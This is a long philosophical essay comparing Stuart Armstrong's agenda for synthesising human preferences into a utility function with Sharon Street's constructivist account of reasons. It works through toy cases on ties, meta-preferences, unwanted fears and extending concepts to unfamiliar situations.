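The full formula also multiplies both terms by $w$, but the minimum stays at $d = 0$, so the dishes tie however large $w$ is.

The remaining $2w^2$ measures how badly the tie fits her preferences. It is 0.02 if $w$ is 0.1, 200 if $w$ is 10, and zero for a customer who doesn't mind which dish she gets. But the machine outputs only the utility function, which doesn't include this number. An AI that relied on the function would treat a woman agonising over whether to marry or enter a convent the same way as a shopper choosing between two identical tins of soup. Designers could record the misfit and have the AI consult the person whenever it is large.

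The conflict may disappear even earlier. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, the machine first averages the robot's answers to different wordings of the same question. If half of Nina's answers favour the soup by 5 and the other half favour the salad by 5, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 5. The model's first synthesis does not use standard deviations, so it would produce no preference between the dishes.

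### A free roll

Now the café offers a free roll with the soup, and Nina likes soup with a roll better than soup without one. If the soup and the salad really tie, then

$$u(\text{soup with roll}) > u(\text{soup}) = u(\text{salad}),$$

and she must prefer the soup with a roll to the salad. She may deny this and say that she is still just as torn.

Philosophers call this line of thought the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports that R. Duncan Luce presented a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, and that Leonard Savage had hinted at the idea in 1954. The best-known example is Joseph Raz's, from 1986. Someone could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If they were equally good, any slight improvement to the legal career would make it the better choice. It doesn't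 seem that it would, so the two careers aren't equally good either.

Raz's example of choosing between law and music is more convincing than the example of choosing between soup and salad. A free roll probably would settle the lunch choice for most customers, which suggests that they were close to indifferent. A slightly larger office wouldn't settle the choice between law and music. The person choosing a career is also in a more coherent state than Nina, because she judges that neither option is better, whereas Nina judges that each is better than the other.

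The least-squares rule gives odd results if Nina remains torn after the café adds the roll. Let her preference for having the roll with her soup have a weight of 1, and let all her opposed preferences, with and without the roll, have a weight of 5. Put the salad at 0, the plain soup at $s$ and the soup with a roll at $p$. Apart from a constant, the machine minimises

$$(p - s - 1)^2 + 10s^2 + 10p^2,$$

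which gives $s = -1/12$ and $p = 1/12$. The value of the roll has shrunk from 1 to $1/6$. The machine also now ranks the salad above the plain soup, although the two tied before anyone mentioned a roll and Nina is as torn between them as ever.

Averaging her answers first doesn't remove the problem. Her preferences then connect the two soups to each other but not to the salad, so the machine gives both groups the same average utility. The plain soup gets $-1/2$, the salad 0 and the soup with a roll $1/2$. The order is the same, and again nothing Nina said supports it.

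### Neither better nor equal

If two options are equally good, anything better than one is also better than the other. This isn't true of Raz's two careers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good, and incomparable when no positive relation of value holds between them. A utility function can't represent either case, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

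Philosophers disagree about what the small-improvement argument proves. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, uses it to argue that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative, but they worked in fields too different for them to be exactly equal. She still thinks we can compare them. Mozart was clearly more creative than some bad sculptor, and a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, leads from that one to Michelangelo. Chang finds it implausible that one small step in the series could make comparison impossible.

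Espinoza (2008) objects in *The small improvement argument* that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness. "Better than" may have borderline cases, just as "bald" does. If so, it could be indeterminate whether law is better than music, worse or equally good. Other critics suspect that one career is better and people don't know which.

If the same is true of preferences and Nina doesn't know her own, further questions might reveal that she prefers one dish, and the machine's tie would be a mistake. If her preference is vague, the tie is still too precise. Suppose that any gap from $-5$ to 5 between the soup and the salad would be a fair reading of her attitudes. Adding a roll worth 1 to the soup moves the range to between $-4$ and 6, so it is still unclear which dish she prefers. An improvement worth 6 would move it to between 1 and 11, and she would prefer the soup on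 every reading. The machine sets the original gap at exactly 0, which is only one of the fair readings, so the roll is enough to make it rank the soup first. Espinoza's objection may therefore defeat the case for incomparability without making it any more accurate to represent Nina with a single utility function.

Street can leave the comparison open. Suppose Nina gives up her contradictory judgments. She now thinks the soup's warmth is a reason to have the soup, the salad's freshness is a reason to have the salad, and neither reason outweighs the other. She also thinks the roll is a reason to have the soup with it rather than without it. She can hold all these judgments at once, because ranking every pair of dishes is not a constitutive requirement. She therefore has conclusive reason to prefer the soup with a roll to the plain soup, but not to prefer either of them to the salad. Schwartz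 and Velasco could agree only if their ranking of options can have gaps. If it gave every option a number, and the plain soup and the salad tied, the soup with a roll would rank above the salad.

Leaving comparisons open can make a person worse off. If Nina is willing to swap dishes whenever neither seems better, she might exchange her soup and roll for the salad, and then the salad for plain soup, losing the roll and gaining nothing. Following a utility function would rule out this loss, but Nina can also prevent it by refusing any dish that is worse than one she has already given up. She would have to remember her earlier choices, but she wouldn't have to put a number on every dish. A machine could follow this rule for her, though it would still need some way to choose when her preferences didn't settle the matter. It could flip a coin to pick her lunch, but it should ask her if the choice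 were about her career.

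## The fear of flying: preferences about one's own preferences

Nina had no view about which of her two judgments should count. In other conflicts people do have a view, and it may go against a feeling they can't get rid of. Most people fear touching fire and are glad they do. But someone can fear flying, know that planes are safe and wish the fear would go away.

The fear of fire and the fear of flying are both examples from Armstrong's agenda. He calls such fears aliefs, a philosophers' term for automatic reactions that can persist whatever a person believes, and suggests that the machine could record them as unconscious partial preferences. The fear of fire then causes no difficulty, but the fear of flying does, because the same person has a meta-preference against it.

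### What remains of an unwanted fear

Suppose Clara is going to visit her sister. Flying instead of taking the train would give her an extra day there, which she wants with an illustrative weight of 2. Her fear of flying has a weight of 4, and her meta-preference against the fear has a weight of 3, also for illustration. Without the meta-preference, flying would score $2 - 4 = -2$ compared with taking the train. But in Armstrong's synthesis, meta-preferences change the weights of other preferences, so the fear's weight falls to $4 - 3 = 1$, and flying scores $2 - 1 = 1$.

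On Street's view, the strength of the fear matters only if Clara takes it to be a reason to avoid planes. If she judges that it isn't one, and this judgment withstands scrutiny, only the extra day counts, so Street's view favours flying, as Armstrong's machine does. The two would differ if Clara cared less about the extra day and its weight were 0.5. Armstrong's machine would then favour the train because of a fear she disowns. On Street's view, she would still have a reason to fly, and the fear would give her no reason not to.

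*Aligning with the Good* (Mitchell-Yellin, 2015) illustrates Street's test with a similar case. A man wants to dance but judges that dancing is worthless. That judgment undermines the thought that his desire is a reason to go to a dance party. He might instead conclude that he was wrong about dancing, and then his desire could count as a reason. So the counterpart of a meta-preference in Street's theory is another judgment, which determines whether a feeling counts as a reason at all and is open to the same test as any other judgment.

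Clara may also expect to spend three hours in terror. If she judges this a reason to take the train, Street can count it as one, because Clara is then trying to avoid misery and isn't treating her fear as a sign of danger. Armstrong's machine should likewise record a separate preference for not being miserable. And since Clara wants to be calmer, a course for nervous flyers might help her more than any change to the weights.

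A stronger meta-preference, with a weight of 6 for example, would reduce the fear to 0 but not to $-2$, because someone who rejects a fear of flying needn't enjoy flying for its own sake. Armstrong set this limit in a 2018 post, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*. His example is a person who isn't worried about her weight and withdraws her support from the goal of being slim, but doesn't want to be fat. Clara's meta-preference therefore gives the same result as Street's view at any weight of 4 or more, and leaves some of the fear at lower weights.

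### Discounting and discarding

Armstrong keeps the remainder because he is very reluctant to throw any preference away completely, as he says in *Synthesising divergent preferences* (January 2019). Keeping a very weak preference does little harm, since it makes little difference to most decisions. Discarding preferences makes the utility function simpler, and he thinks most AI catastrophes involve utility functions that are too simple. He sees no clear boundary between good and bad simplicity.

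A reader pointed out that weak preferences can do harm. Suppose a machine adds up a thousand of them, each meant to have limited influence, but a mistake in defining one lets its value reach a million. The machine will then pursue that one and neglect the rest. Armstrong agreed, replying that keeping every preference is necessary for a good result but not sufficient. His argument for keeping them therefore depends on putting them on a suitable common scale, and he admits that none of the methods he knows has particularly nice properties.

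By March, Armstrong seemed more willing to discard preferences. In *A theory of human values*, he was very willing to let a person's meta-preferences reduce an ordinary preference to zero, but he was less sure about identity preferences, which he combines by a smoothed minimum. Suppose a retired boxer needs to feel tough and wishes he didn't. He scores 0 for toughness and 2 for kindness, so his smoothed minimum is about 0.24. Armstrong suggested raising the starting point of the unwanted preference instead of deleting it. If this raises the boxer's toughness score to 3, his combined score is about 2.27 and kindness becomes the main concern. His combined score would still fall a great deal if he became much less tough.

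Partial discounting looks most attractive when a person only half rejects a feeling. In Armstrong's example, amusement-park rides are extremely safe, and nobody wants to be crippled with fear at the thought of one, but nobody wants a ride to feel perfectly bland and safe either. If the machine reduces the weight of a rider's fear from 4 to 1, she might avoid the most violent ride but still go to the park. Ignoring the fear entirely would lose something she cares about.

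The smaller weight only makes the fear count less against riding. It doesn't capture her wish to be a little frightened, which is a separate preference for a moderate amount of fear. Street can also allow for degrees, since the rider might judge that a mild scare is a reason to ride and that terror is a strong reason not to. But many riders have probably never made such judgments. Armstrong's machine could still work from their half-hearted attitudes, whereas Street's account requires them to have taken something to be a reason.

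### When the meta-preference should lose

In an earlier post, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong assumed that higher-order preferences take precedence over all lower ones, rather than letting ordinary preferences compete with meta-preferences. He saw the drawback, since a wish to stop procrastinating is good only if it doesn't stifle the imagination, but he didn't know how to weigh one against the other. A still higher preference for imagination would have to overrule part of the wish to stop procrastinating.

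The post also shows how a sensible meta-preference can go wrong. A diner choosing between apple and blueberry pie orders apple. When the waitress says there is also cherry pie, he switches to blueberry. Most people would rather not choose like this, so they might adopt the principle that options they don't take shouldn't affect their choice. But this principle is too crude, because it rules out the reasonable manners of a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake. If someone else had eaten the largest slice first, he would have taken a different one.

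Under strict precedence, the guest can keep his wish not to seem greedy only if he has a third preference, ranked above the principle, that supports it. Under the 2019 agenda, he can keep it simply because it is stronger than the principle. His case is probably the best argument for letting a strong desire override a weak meta-preference, because people often form general principles by thinking about a few cases, and a strong desire may reflect something the principle overlooks. But the desire may also be an addiction, and its strength alone doesn't show which it is.

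A commenter on *A theory of human values* worried that many people have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong replied that in those cases he would give more weight to their preferences. That could protect someone whose harsh ideals lead her to condemn everything she enjoys. But if the designers decide which meta-preferences are terrible, they are applying their own values to her. Street's test is whether the ideals survive scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments, so the designers would have no such role.

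### Which attitudes speak for a person

Philosophers had long argued about whether preferences about preferences have special authority. Harry Frankfurt held in 1971 that people have wishes about which of their desires move them to act, and he called these wishes higher-order volitions. His unwilling addict wants a drug but wants not to act on that desire. If he takes the drug anyway, he is overcome by the desire, because his higher-order volition represents what he really wants. By the same reasoning, Clara's wish to be free of her fear, rather than the fear itself, represents what she really wants.

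Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a higher-order volition is just another desire. It competes with the person's other desires, and its higher order doesn't explain why it should represent her own standpoint better than they do. Supporting it with an even higher-order desire would raise the same question. Watson appealed instead to a person's values, meaning what she thinks worthwhile. On this view, Clara can disown her fear because she sees nothing worthwhile in acting on it.

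Armstrong's procedure avoids part of this objection, since it doesn't assume that the meta-preference represents Clara's own point of view. The meta-preference has a weight like any other preference and can be outweighed. But it still has an advantage over the fear, because it can lower the fear's weight but not vice versa. Armstrong builds this in because he thinks meta-preferences are a crucial feature of human beings. That is a reason to include them, but it doesn't explain why lower-level preferences shouldn't also affect the weights of meta-preferences.

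Street's view resembles Watson's, and Michael Bratman criticised it for this in 2012. As Mitchell-Yellin explains, Bratman thinks a person's standpoint also includes commitments of the will, such as policies about how to deliberate. Unlike value judgments, these commitments don't imply that anyone who chose otherwise would be mistaken. He borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must either look after his sick mother or leave to join the Free French. The young man can commit to leaving without thinking another man in his position ought to leave too. Likewise, parents don't think strangers are mistaken in not loving their children as they do.

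If Bratman is right, Clara could adopt a personal policy of not letting her fear influence her travel plans. Another nervous flyer could adopt the opposite policy, and neither would have to think the other mistaken.

Mitchell-Yellin replies that judging something valuable differs from valuing it. He judges that a life of meditation on a mountaintop is worthwhile, but it isn't for him. To value it, he would also need to be emotionally attuned to it, see reason to be so, and have certain motivations. His judgment commits him only to thinking that everyone should respect such a life and let people pursue it. The young man's decision seems to bring the same commitment, because he would want others to respect it and would plead his case if his family protested. In practice, value judgments require no more agreement from other people than Bratman's commitments do. Mitchell-Yellin concludes that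 Street can build a standpoint from the judgments about worth that accompany what a person actually values.

The first part of this reply is persuasive, but the conclusion concedes a good deal to Bratman. Two people could agree that meditation and philosophy are both worthwhile, though only one is drawn to meditation. On Mitchell-Yellin's account, their standpoints differ because their emotions and motivations differ. He mentions a referee's simpler answer, that the judgments could be about what is valuable relative to a particular person. This fits Street's definition of a reason as a reason for someone. A mother can judge that her son's school play is a reason for her to leave work early without thinking it gives her colleagues one.

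### Preferences about the method

Clara might also have synthesis meta-preferences, which are preferences about how the machine combines her other preferences. For example, a philosopher may want to give extra weight to higher-order preferences or to simple ones. Armstrong allows both. He doesn't allow "$U_H$ should be simple" as a synthesis meta-preference, because it concerns the finished utility function rather than how the machine builds it.

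The machine needs some method for combining these preferences before it can determine which method the person prefers. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises Armstrong's answer, which is to sort preferences into levels and work from the top down. The machine combines the highest level by the default method, uses the result to set the method for the next level, and so on down to ordinary preferences. Armstrong would let people control more of this process if someone found a method that always produced an answer and didn't let preferences strengthen themselves through feedback.

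Even with this ordering, the result depends on how much weight the designers give the default. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, the default result is $9.84\,V_r + 9.22\,V_b$, and granting the robot's wish to have each weight reduced by its standard deviation would change it to $9\,V_r + 8.40\,V_b$. The model takes a weighted average of the two, with weight $d$ for the default and $w$ for the robot's wish. If $w$ and $d$ are equal, the average is $9.42\,V_r + 8.81\,V_b$.

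Here the choice of $d$ hardly matters, because both methods rank the robot's options in much the same way. It can matter a great deal for a person. Suppose that Clara has no meta-preference against her fear but, like the robot, wants changeable preferences to count for less. Her fear has an average weight of 4 and a standard deviation of 3, because it almost disappears between trips. Her wish for the extra day is a steady 2. The default gives flying a score of $-2$, while her own method gives it $2 - (4 - 3) = 1$. The mixture is

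$$\frac{-2d + w}{d + w},$$

so she flies only if $w$ is more than twice $d$. If $w$ is 3, she flies when the designers set $d$ at 1 and takes the train when they set it at 2. Clara's preferences determine $w$, but nothing in her determines $d$. *A theory of human values* concedes that the weight a meta-preference needs before it seriously changes the method is "somewhat arbitrary".

Greif doubts that people normally have a view about the order in which to consider their values. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong similarly doubts that many people have strong intuitions about how to resolve conflicts between methods. He suspects that those who do mostly want to favor a particular value. If both are right, the default will largely determine the result for most people. Armstrong can accept this, and compares his starting design to giving the designer of a racing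 car four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, but Street can't fill the gap with an arbitrary default.

Schwartz and Velasco would object to synthesis meta-preferences themselves, because they want the method of ranking options to be independent of the values it ranks. Their model is logic, where the conclusion of an argument depends on its premises, but whether it follows from them doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. In the same way, Clara's attitudes can entail buying a plane ticket even if she denies that they do. If she could change what her values entail by preferring a different rule, it would be much harder for her to be wrong about this.

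They could still take account of Clara's wish about changeable preferences by ranking it with her other values. Flying would then satisfy one more of her values, and the ranking rule would stay the same. Armstrong's procedure also has a fixed rule at the top, since Clara can't alter the method that combines her highest-level preferences. The disagreement is over how much of the method below that rule she can change.

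### Preferences that support themselves

Feedback is a danger because some meta-preferences apply to themselves. "I want a simple moral system" is a simple preference. Suppose it has a weight of 2 and adds its own weight to every simple preference. It raises itself to 4, then to 8, and soon outweighs everything else, although the person never wanted simplicity that much. "I want complexity in my values" is also simple. If it starts at 2 and subtracts its own weight from every simple preference, it reduces itself to 0. At 0 it no longer lowers anything, so its weight should return to 2, and the process starts again.

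The 2019 agenda prevents both results by ordering meta-preferences. Some people's meta-preferences may not fit such an order, and Armstrong leaves self-referential ones, such as "all simple meta-preferences should be penalised", as an open problem. His 2018 method instead sets each value's endorsement of itself to zero and allows values to refer to one another. It handles loops by putting the values in some order, adjusting each one by how much the earlier ones endorse it, and averaging the results over every possible order.

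For example, suppose a love of simplicity has a weight of 4, a love of complexity has a weight of 3, and each subtracts its current weight from the other. If simplicity comes first, it stays at 4 and reduces complexity to 0. If complexity comes first, it stays at 3 and reduces simplicity to 1. Averaging the two orders gives simplicity 2.5 and complexity 1.5. No single order decides the outcome, which is a kind of answer to the difficulty Greif raised for Street. But averaging the orders is again Armstrong's choice.

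Street also doesn't let a judgment support itself, because she tests each judgment only against the person's *other* judgments. Greif objects that this rule doesn't come from the nature of valuing. In logic, every statement follows from itself. If a man values his life because he values his life, his reasoning may be strange or even irrational, but he plainly wants to go on living. If the rule were one of Street's constitutive requirements, she would have to say that he has stopped valuing his life, which would be odd.

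Greif seems right that the man still values his life. But Street needn't deny this, because she uses the ban on judgments counting in their own support to define when a judgment is correct, not when someone is making one. Without the ban, every judgment would count as correct and nobody could be mistaken about a value. That is a good reason for the ban, although it is based on the requirements of a theory of correctness, not on the concept of valuing.

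Street's theory also depends on longer loops, such as the mutual support that makes the allergic woman's judgment about a long life a deep one. Armstrong's ordering would block such loops among meta-preferences, since any loop can inflate weights. It is hard to say why two judgments can strengthen each other when one can't strengthen itself, unless the second adds something new, as the allergic woman's hope of seeing her children grow up seems to do.

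### How far idealisation goes

Philosophers often call the state in which someone has revised her principles and particular judgments until they fit together a reflective equilibrium. Armstrong says that the utility function he constructs for a person isn't a reflective equilibrium or any other ideal version of what her preferences should be. He told the Future of Life Institute that such an equilibrium is easy to reach by having very simple preferences, or almost none. Self-consistency also doesn't limit how much a person's preferences can change before she reaches it. If many different people would end up with similar values, he thinks the process must be discarding much of what they started with.

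Armstrong illustrates the danger with an imagined version of himself who wants to become more compassionate. At each step he extends his compassion and becomes someone who wants to extend it further. He comes to value insects, and then rocks, as much as humans. Finally he eliminates humanity because people can damage mountains. The trouble comes from idealising each new version of oneself without a rule for stopping. Armstrong does not object to wanting to be an idealised version of oneself, which he expects to be fairly close to the original.

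Idealisation therefore enters his procedure only through meta-preferences the person already has. Philosophers will tend to get more idealised utility functions because they care more about consistency. *A theory of human values* applies this to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Someone may wish that her preferences were more like the ones this process would produce. The AI should count that wish but not the extrapolated preferences themselves, because they would arise in circumstances far from her ordinary life.

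One-step hypotheticals exclude long chains of persuasion, but a person may hold a meta-preference that, applied literally, would bring them back: "if a long theory sounds convincing to me, I want to believe it". Armstrong suggests that this meta-preference might cancel out, because many incompatible theories could sound convincing to the same person.

A commenter raised the harder case of the philosopher William MacAskill, who apparently wants to work out his values by doing philosophy. Respecting that wish seems to require a machine that can do philosophy well. Armstrong replied that his system would probably produce something MacAskill found understandable but untidy, with features he would have preferred to leave out. This reply is consistent with aiming for an adequate result, but it is a weak answer to someone whose strongest meta-preference is to get the philosophy right.

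Street also starts from the person as she is, but corrects for the person's false beliefs and follows what the person's judgments entail, however far that goes. The compassionate man's final conclusion would count only if it withstood scrutiny from the standpoint of his present judgments, which presumably include a firm one against eliminating humanity. It wouldn't be enough that a series of later selves approved each step.

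### Asking people

*Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that the systems that choose what people see online can't infer second-order preferences from behaviour. Someone who clicks on celebrity gossip may wish she weren't tempted by it, but her clicks record only the temptation. The paper concludes that a better system could hardly avoid asking users what they want it to recommend. Similarly, Clara's train tickets wouldn't reveal that she dislikes her fear of flying.

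An experiment in *From Weights to Words* (2026) comes close to asking people which of their preferences they endorse. A model infers a participant's preferences from choices between pairs of options. In one version, it then describes its three strongest inferences in words, and the participant affirms or removes each one. This resembles Street's exclusion more than Armstrong's discount, since a preference is either kept or removed, not given less weight. But someone might remove an inference either because it is false or because it is true and she wishes it weren't. Clara could remove "you avoid flying" for the second reason, and a machine that treated the inference as false would book her a seat without allowing for her fear.

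Even a clear answer leaves open how much the meta-preference should count. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) notes that little is known about how users weigh the values they want in a news feed against one another. A stated value may also need interpreting, because *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that people define even an apparently shared value such as truthfulness in conflicting ways. Two people who both want to be free of bias might therefore want the machine to discount different preferences.

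A longer conversation could help a person who wants to think before answering. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to guide people through reflection on their values, on the grounds that people often form preferences by reflecting and don't have them ready-made. But the conversation would produce some of the preferences it recorded, an effect that Armstrong's short questions are meant to avoid.

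Kanwal and Tran propose meta-preferences, including inner coherence, reflective endorsement and limits on the AI's influence, to govern how interaction with an AI changes people's preferences. They present these as explicit normative choices within their framework, and say that other choices are possible. The designers' choice of coherence would apply even to a person who didn't care about it.

People may also misjudge which method predicts their preferences best. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared giving an AI written instructions with giving it examples of a person's choices. As few as two choices predicted a participant's preferences as well as her instructions did, yet participants often picked the less accurate method. Armstrong's procedure would treat a wish to use written instructions as a synthesis meta-preference and weigh it against the default.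 On Street's view, a person who only wants the AI to predict her accurately has a reason to let it learn from her choices, even if she trusts her instructions more. If she also values speaking for herself, she might have a reason to write instructions anyway.

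## Unfamiliar objects: situations a person's values do not cover

A machine that asks people about their preferences will eventually encounter things their answers don't cover, however well it asks. In Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning*, purple cubes and purple eggs come down a conveyor belt to a robot whose preferences concern only red cubes and blue eggs.

Suppose the robot has the utility function $9.84\,V_r + 9.22\,V_b$, in which only the bins matter. Armstrong gives three ways of extending it:

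- The robot could ignore purple objects. The designers would then need a sharp boundary between a slightly purple rube and a slightly reddish purple cube. An object on one side of the boundary would be worth 9.84 in the rube bin, and a nearly identical object on the other side would be worth nothing.
- The robot could treat a purple cube as partly a rube. If it counts as half a rube, it is worth 4.92 in the rube bin.
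- The robot could start using the two middle bins, putting purple cubes in the second and purple eggs in the third.

All three agree about every ordinary rube and blegg, so the robot's existing preferences about them give no basis for choosing one. Armstrong says the choice will depend on how the machine-learning system extends concepts, on the designers' defaults, or on the robot's meta-preferences.

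Then a purple icosahedron arrives, a solid with twenty flat faces. It is nearly round, like an egg, but has sharp edges, like a cube. The robot associates rubes and bleggs most strongly with their colours, but colour doesn't help here. Its next strongest association is with how sharp their edges are, perhaps because it has sensitive fingers, so it treats the icosahedron as closer to a rube. Another robot with the same preferences about rubes and bleggs but less sensitive fingers might treat it as closer to a blegg.

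### A button that stops the strange objects

Objects of every shape and texture then arrive, some alive and some floating in the air. The robot can press a button to stop them, but this won't bring it more rubes or bleggs. If its utility depends only on the bins, it gains nothing by pressing the button, because it can ignore the strange objects. But under its first utility function, it loses 4.44 each time a rube leaves the room on the belt and 2 each time a blegg does.

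Suppose a strange object counts as half a rube and three tenths of a blegg. (The fractions needn't add up to 1, since a rube glued to a blegg would count fully as both.) The robot could lose $0.5 \times 4.44 + 0.3 \times 2 = 2.82$ by letting the object pass, $0.3 \times 8.60 = 2.58$ by putting it in the rube bin, and $0.5 \times 10.46 = 5.23$ by putting it in the blegg bin. If the robot has no floor space left for the object and considers only what it might lose, it should give up as much as 2.58, the smallest of these possible losses, to keep the object away.

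However, the object would also earn 5.23 in the rube bin for resembling a rube, a net gain of 2.65. A robot that counted gains and losses equally would have no reason to press the button. Armstrong gets the cautious result by assuming that possible losses in ambiguous situations matter more than possible gains, which is not among the preferences he gave the robot.

### Natural food and willing slaves

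Armstrong's agenda applies similar rules to people. When the machine extends a person's preferences to every possible world, it gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, such as heaven, hell or a world where plants are conscious. People have no experience of these situations, and a conscious plant might not be a plant in the ordinary sense. Someone might still feel certain how to treat conscious plants, and Armstrong acknowledges that the lower weight would then come from an assumption of the procedure rather than from that person's own doubt.

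Some ordinary concepts also become unclear in new cases. A shopper who prefers natural food may assume that it is healthy, traditional and non-polluting. Armstrong would have the machine judge new cases by these associations, because they apply more clearly than "natural" does. Suppose yeast in a tank can make milk that is as healthy as cow's milk and pollutes less, but is not traditional. If low pollution has a weight of 2 for her and tradition a weight of 1, the machine will favour the new milk.

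On Street's view, this is right if the person thinks being natural is a reason to buy something only because of what usually goes with it. If she thinks it is a reason in itself, the machine has replaced her value with others. Armstrong allows for a similar difference over genetic modification. Someone who objects only to laboratory techniques could accept selective breeding that produced the same crop, but someone wary of all such optimisation could not.

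A person can also misjudge what she would want in an unfamiliar situation. In *Models of preferences in distant situations*, a rich man says he would save if he were poor, but he would actually spend. His later preference might also depend on whether medical bills, alcoholism or a bad investment had made him poor, so an AI that could influence how he became poor could influence what he wanted. Armstrong hoped the synthesis would give an acceptable result whichever preference it used.

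For the hardest cases, Armstrong suggested a small penalty. *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019) considers a race of beings that someone has created to enjoy being slaves. Freeing them seems pointless, but creating them seems worse than using robots that aren't conscious. He generalised this into a rule that a situation should count as somewhat bad if the usual associations of a strong preference no longer hold there. The rule doesn't penalise a world just for being unlike ours, so spaceships and lasers are fine if they leave our moral concepts intact.

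### Whether anything is having an experience

One reader, Wei Dai, asked how a machine could extend a preference for positive conscious experiences to arbitrary physical systems. He thought that people extend such concepts by doing philosophy, and that researchers might be able to teach a machine to do the same if they understood the process better. Armstrong instead assigned the problem to symbol grounding, an earlier stage of his procedure.

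Moving the problem to that stage doesn't make it easier. There is no agreed way to check whether a computer is having a pleasant experience, as there is to check whether the robot's symbol for rubes predicts red cubes. In people, pleasant experiences go together with smiles, cheerful reports and certain brain activity. A computer might produce the reports without the brain activity, and the machine judging it would then have to decide which association mattered most, as the robot did with the icosahedron. That method is harmless for sorting objects, but if there is a fact about whether the computer feels anything, the relative strength of someone's associations is poor evidence of it.

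### Extending concepts since 2019

Armstrong later treated such cases as instances of a general problem he calls model splintering. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the concept of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always followed. A police AI with this definition would now arrest heart surgeons, because they stop patients' hearts during some operations. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to new circumstances while preserving as much of its meaning as possible, as doctors did when they redefined death as brain death.

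A concept may have more than one reasonable extension. Armstrong told AXRP that the old idea of temperature split into a quantity in physics and the feeling of warmth. New examples can show a machine where it has to choose between extensions. Armstrong describes a system that learns to label pictures of a zero above a zero or a one above a one. It can learn from a picture of a zero above a one that the two digits can differ, but not which digit the label was supposed to follow.

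In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on a video game. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which a coin always lay at the far right, and then put the coin in random places in 50,000 new levels. The agent mostly kept running to the right and got the coin 59.1% of the time. A simple program that moved right and sometimes jumped got it 55.5% of the time.

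Their own algorithm took images from 50 levels of the new kind, without any information about rewards, and produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand side. A person looked at an image representing each goal and chose the coin. After more training, the agent got the coin 71.7% of the time. A "prudent" agent, which pursued the average of the two goals without an answer from a person, got it 65.4% of the time.

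The experiment shows that a machine can detect an ambiguity in its goal and produce a useful question about it. The paper doesn't explain how the proprietary algorithm found the candidates. The result is also weak evidence about cases where the person has no answer. The experimenters knew that the coin was the goal, whereas Wei Dai couldn't have said which physical systems have experiences.

In *Value generalisation theory of change* (2026), Armstrong says that nobody can define "conscious mind" or "suffering" for all possible futures, although "prevent human suffering" is still a meaningful instruction. He now counts failures of symbol grounding as failures to generalise, and argues that nobody can split AI alignment into simpler problems without also solving generalisation. This weakens his 2019 reply to Wei Dai, which relied on assigning the difficulty to a separate stage.

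Armstrong's second post under that title, from August 2026, sets out a plan for a small research team to build systems that recognise when a situation is new in a way that matters to people's values, work out which concepts apply and then reach a good decision. The plan lists solutions to these three problems among its intended results, so the general problem was still open.

### When nothing follows from a standpoint

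On Street's view, Wei Dai can have reasons he doesn't know about. If he values positive experiences and a particular computer is having one, he has a reason to protect it, even if nobody can ever find out. Ann likewise had a reason to buy a calculator before she knew what it could do. Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* distinguishes cases like this, where a person ought to do something but can't know what it is, from cases where what she ought to do is itself indeterminate.

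As an example of indeterminacy, suppose Irene is dying and wants to go on living, and a computer could run an imperfect copy of her mind. She knows exactly which memories and traits the copy would lack, but her values don't determine whether its existence would count as her going on living.

Irene's other values might still give her a reason to accept the copy. If she cares above all that someone finishes her novel as she planned it, and only the copy could do so, she has a reason to have it made. But suppose she has no such project. If a judgment withstands scrutiny only when her other judgments entail it, the judgment that survival gives her a reason to accept the copy fails, and so does its denial. If compatibility with her other judgments is enough, both pass, although they can't both be correct. Street's best answer is probably that there is no fact about whether survival gives Irene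 a reason to accept.

Unlike Nina, whose judgments about lunch cancelled each other out, Irene has no judgment on the question. Like someone in a dilemma, she may have to make a radical choice, one made for no reason. According to *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)*, Street thinks people may need to make such a choice even when they first adopt a practical standpoint. The blogger doubted that anyone could abandon that standpoint.

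Armstrong's machine has to return a number. Suppose Irene's wish to live has a weight of 10 and the machine counts the copy as four tenths of her, which gives the copy a value of 4. She would also rather leave her children the money that the copy would cost, and this preference has a weight of 3. Subtracting 3 from 4 leaves 1, so the machine recommends the copy. A penalty of 2 for ambiguity would lower the total to $-1$ and reverse the recommendation.

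The two approaches differ less for Irene herself. Street's theory can leave the question open, but Irene must either agree to the copy or let the chance pass. Williams calls the task of giving moral guidance in such cases the Decision Ought Challenge. A constructivist can tell Irene that neither choice would be a mistake by her own standards, and leave the choice to her. If the machine chooses, it follows a rule that doesn't come from her values.

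### Whose caution is it?

Armstrong acknowledged when he proposed the penalty that the person might not share it and that adding it overrides her preferences "to some extent", but he preferred to be prudent when defining someone's values. Her other preferences can outweigh the penalty, and she may have a meta-preference for accepting new ways of life that she would approve of on reflection. But the penalty has the most influence in the situations that her other preferences cover least.

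The machine may be able to handle the case of willing slaves using a preference that many people probably already have. Armstrong told a commenter that we could prefer such beings not to exist even if we wouldn't want to change them once they did. The machine could give this preference as much weight as those people do.

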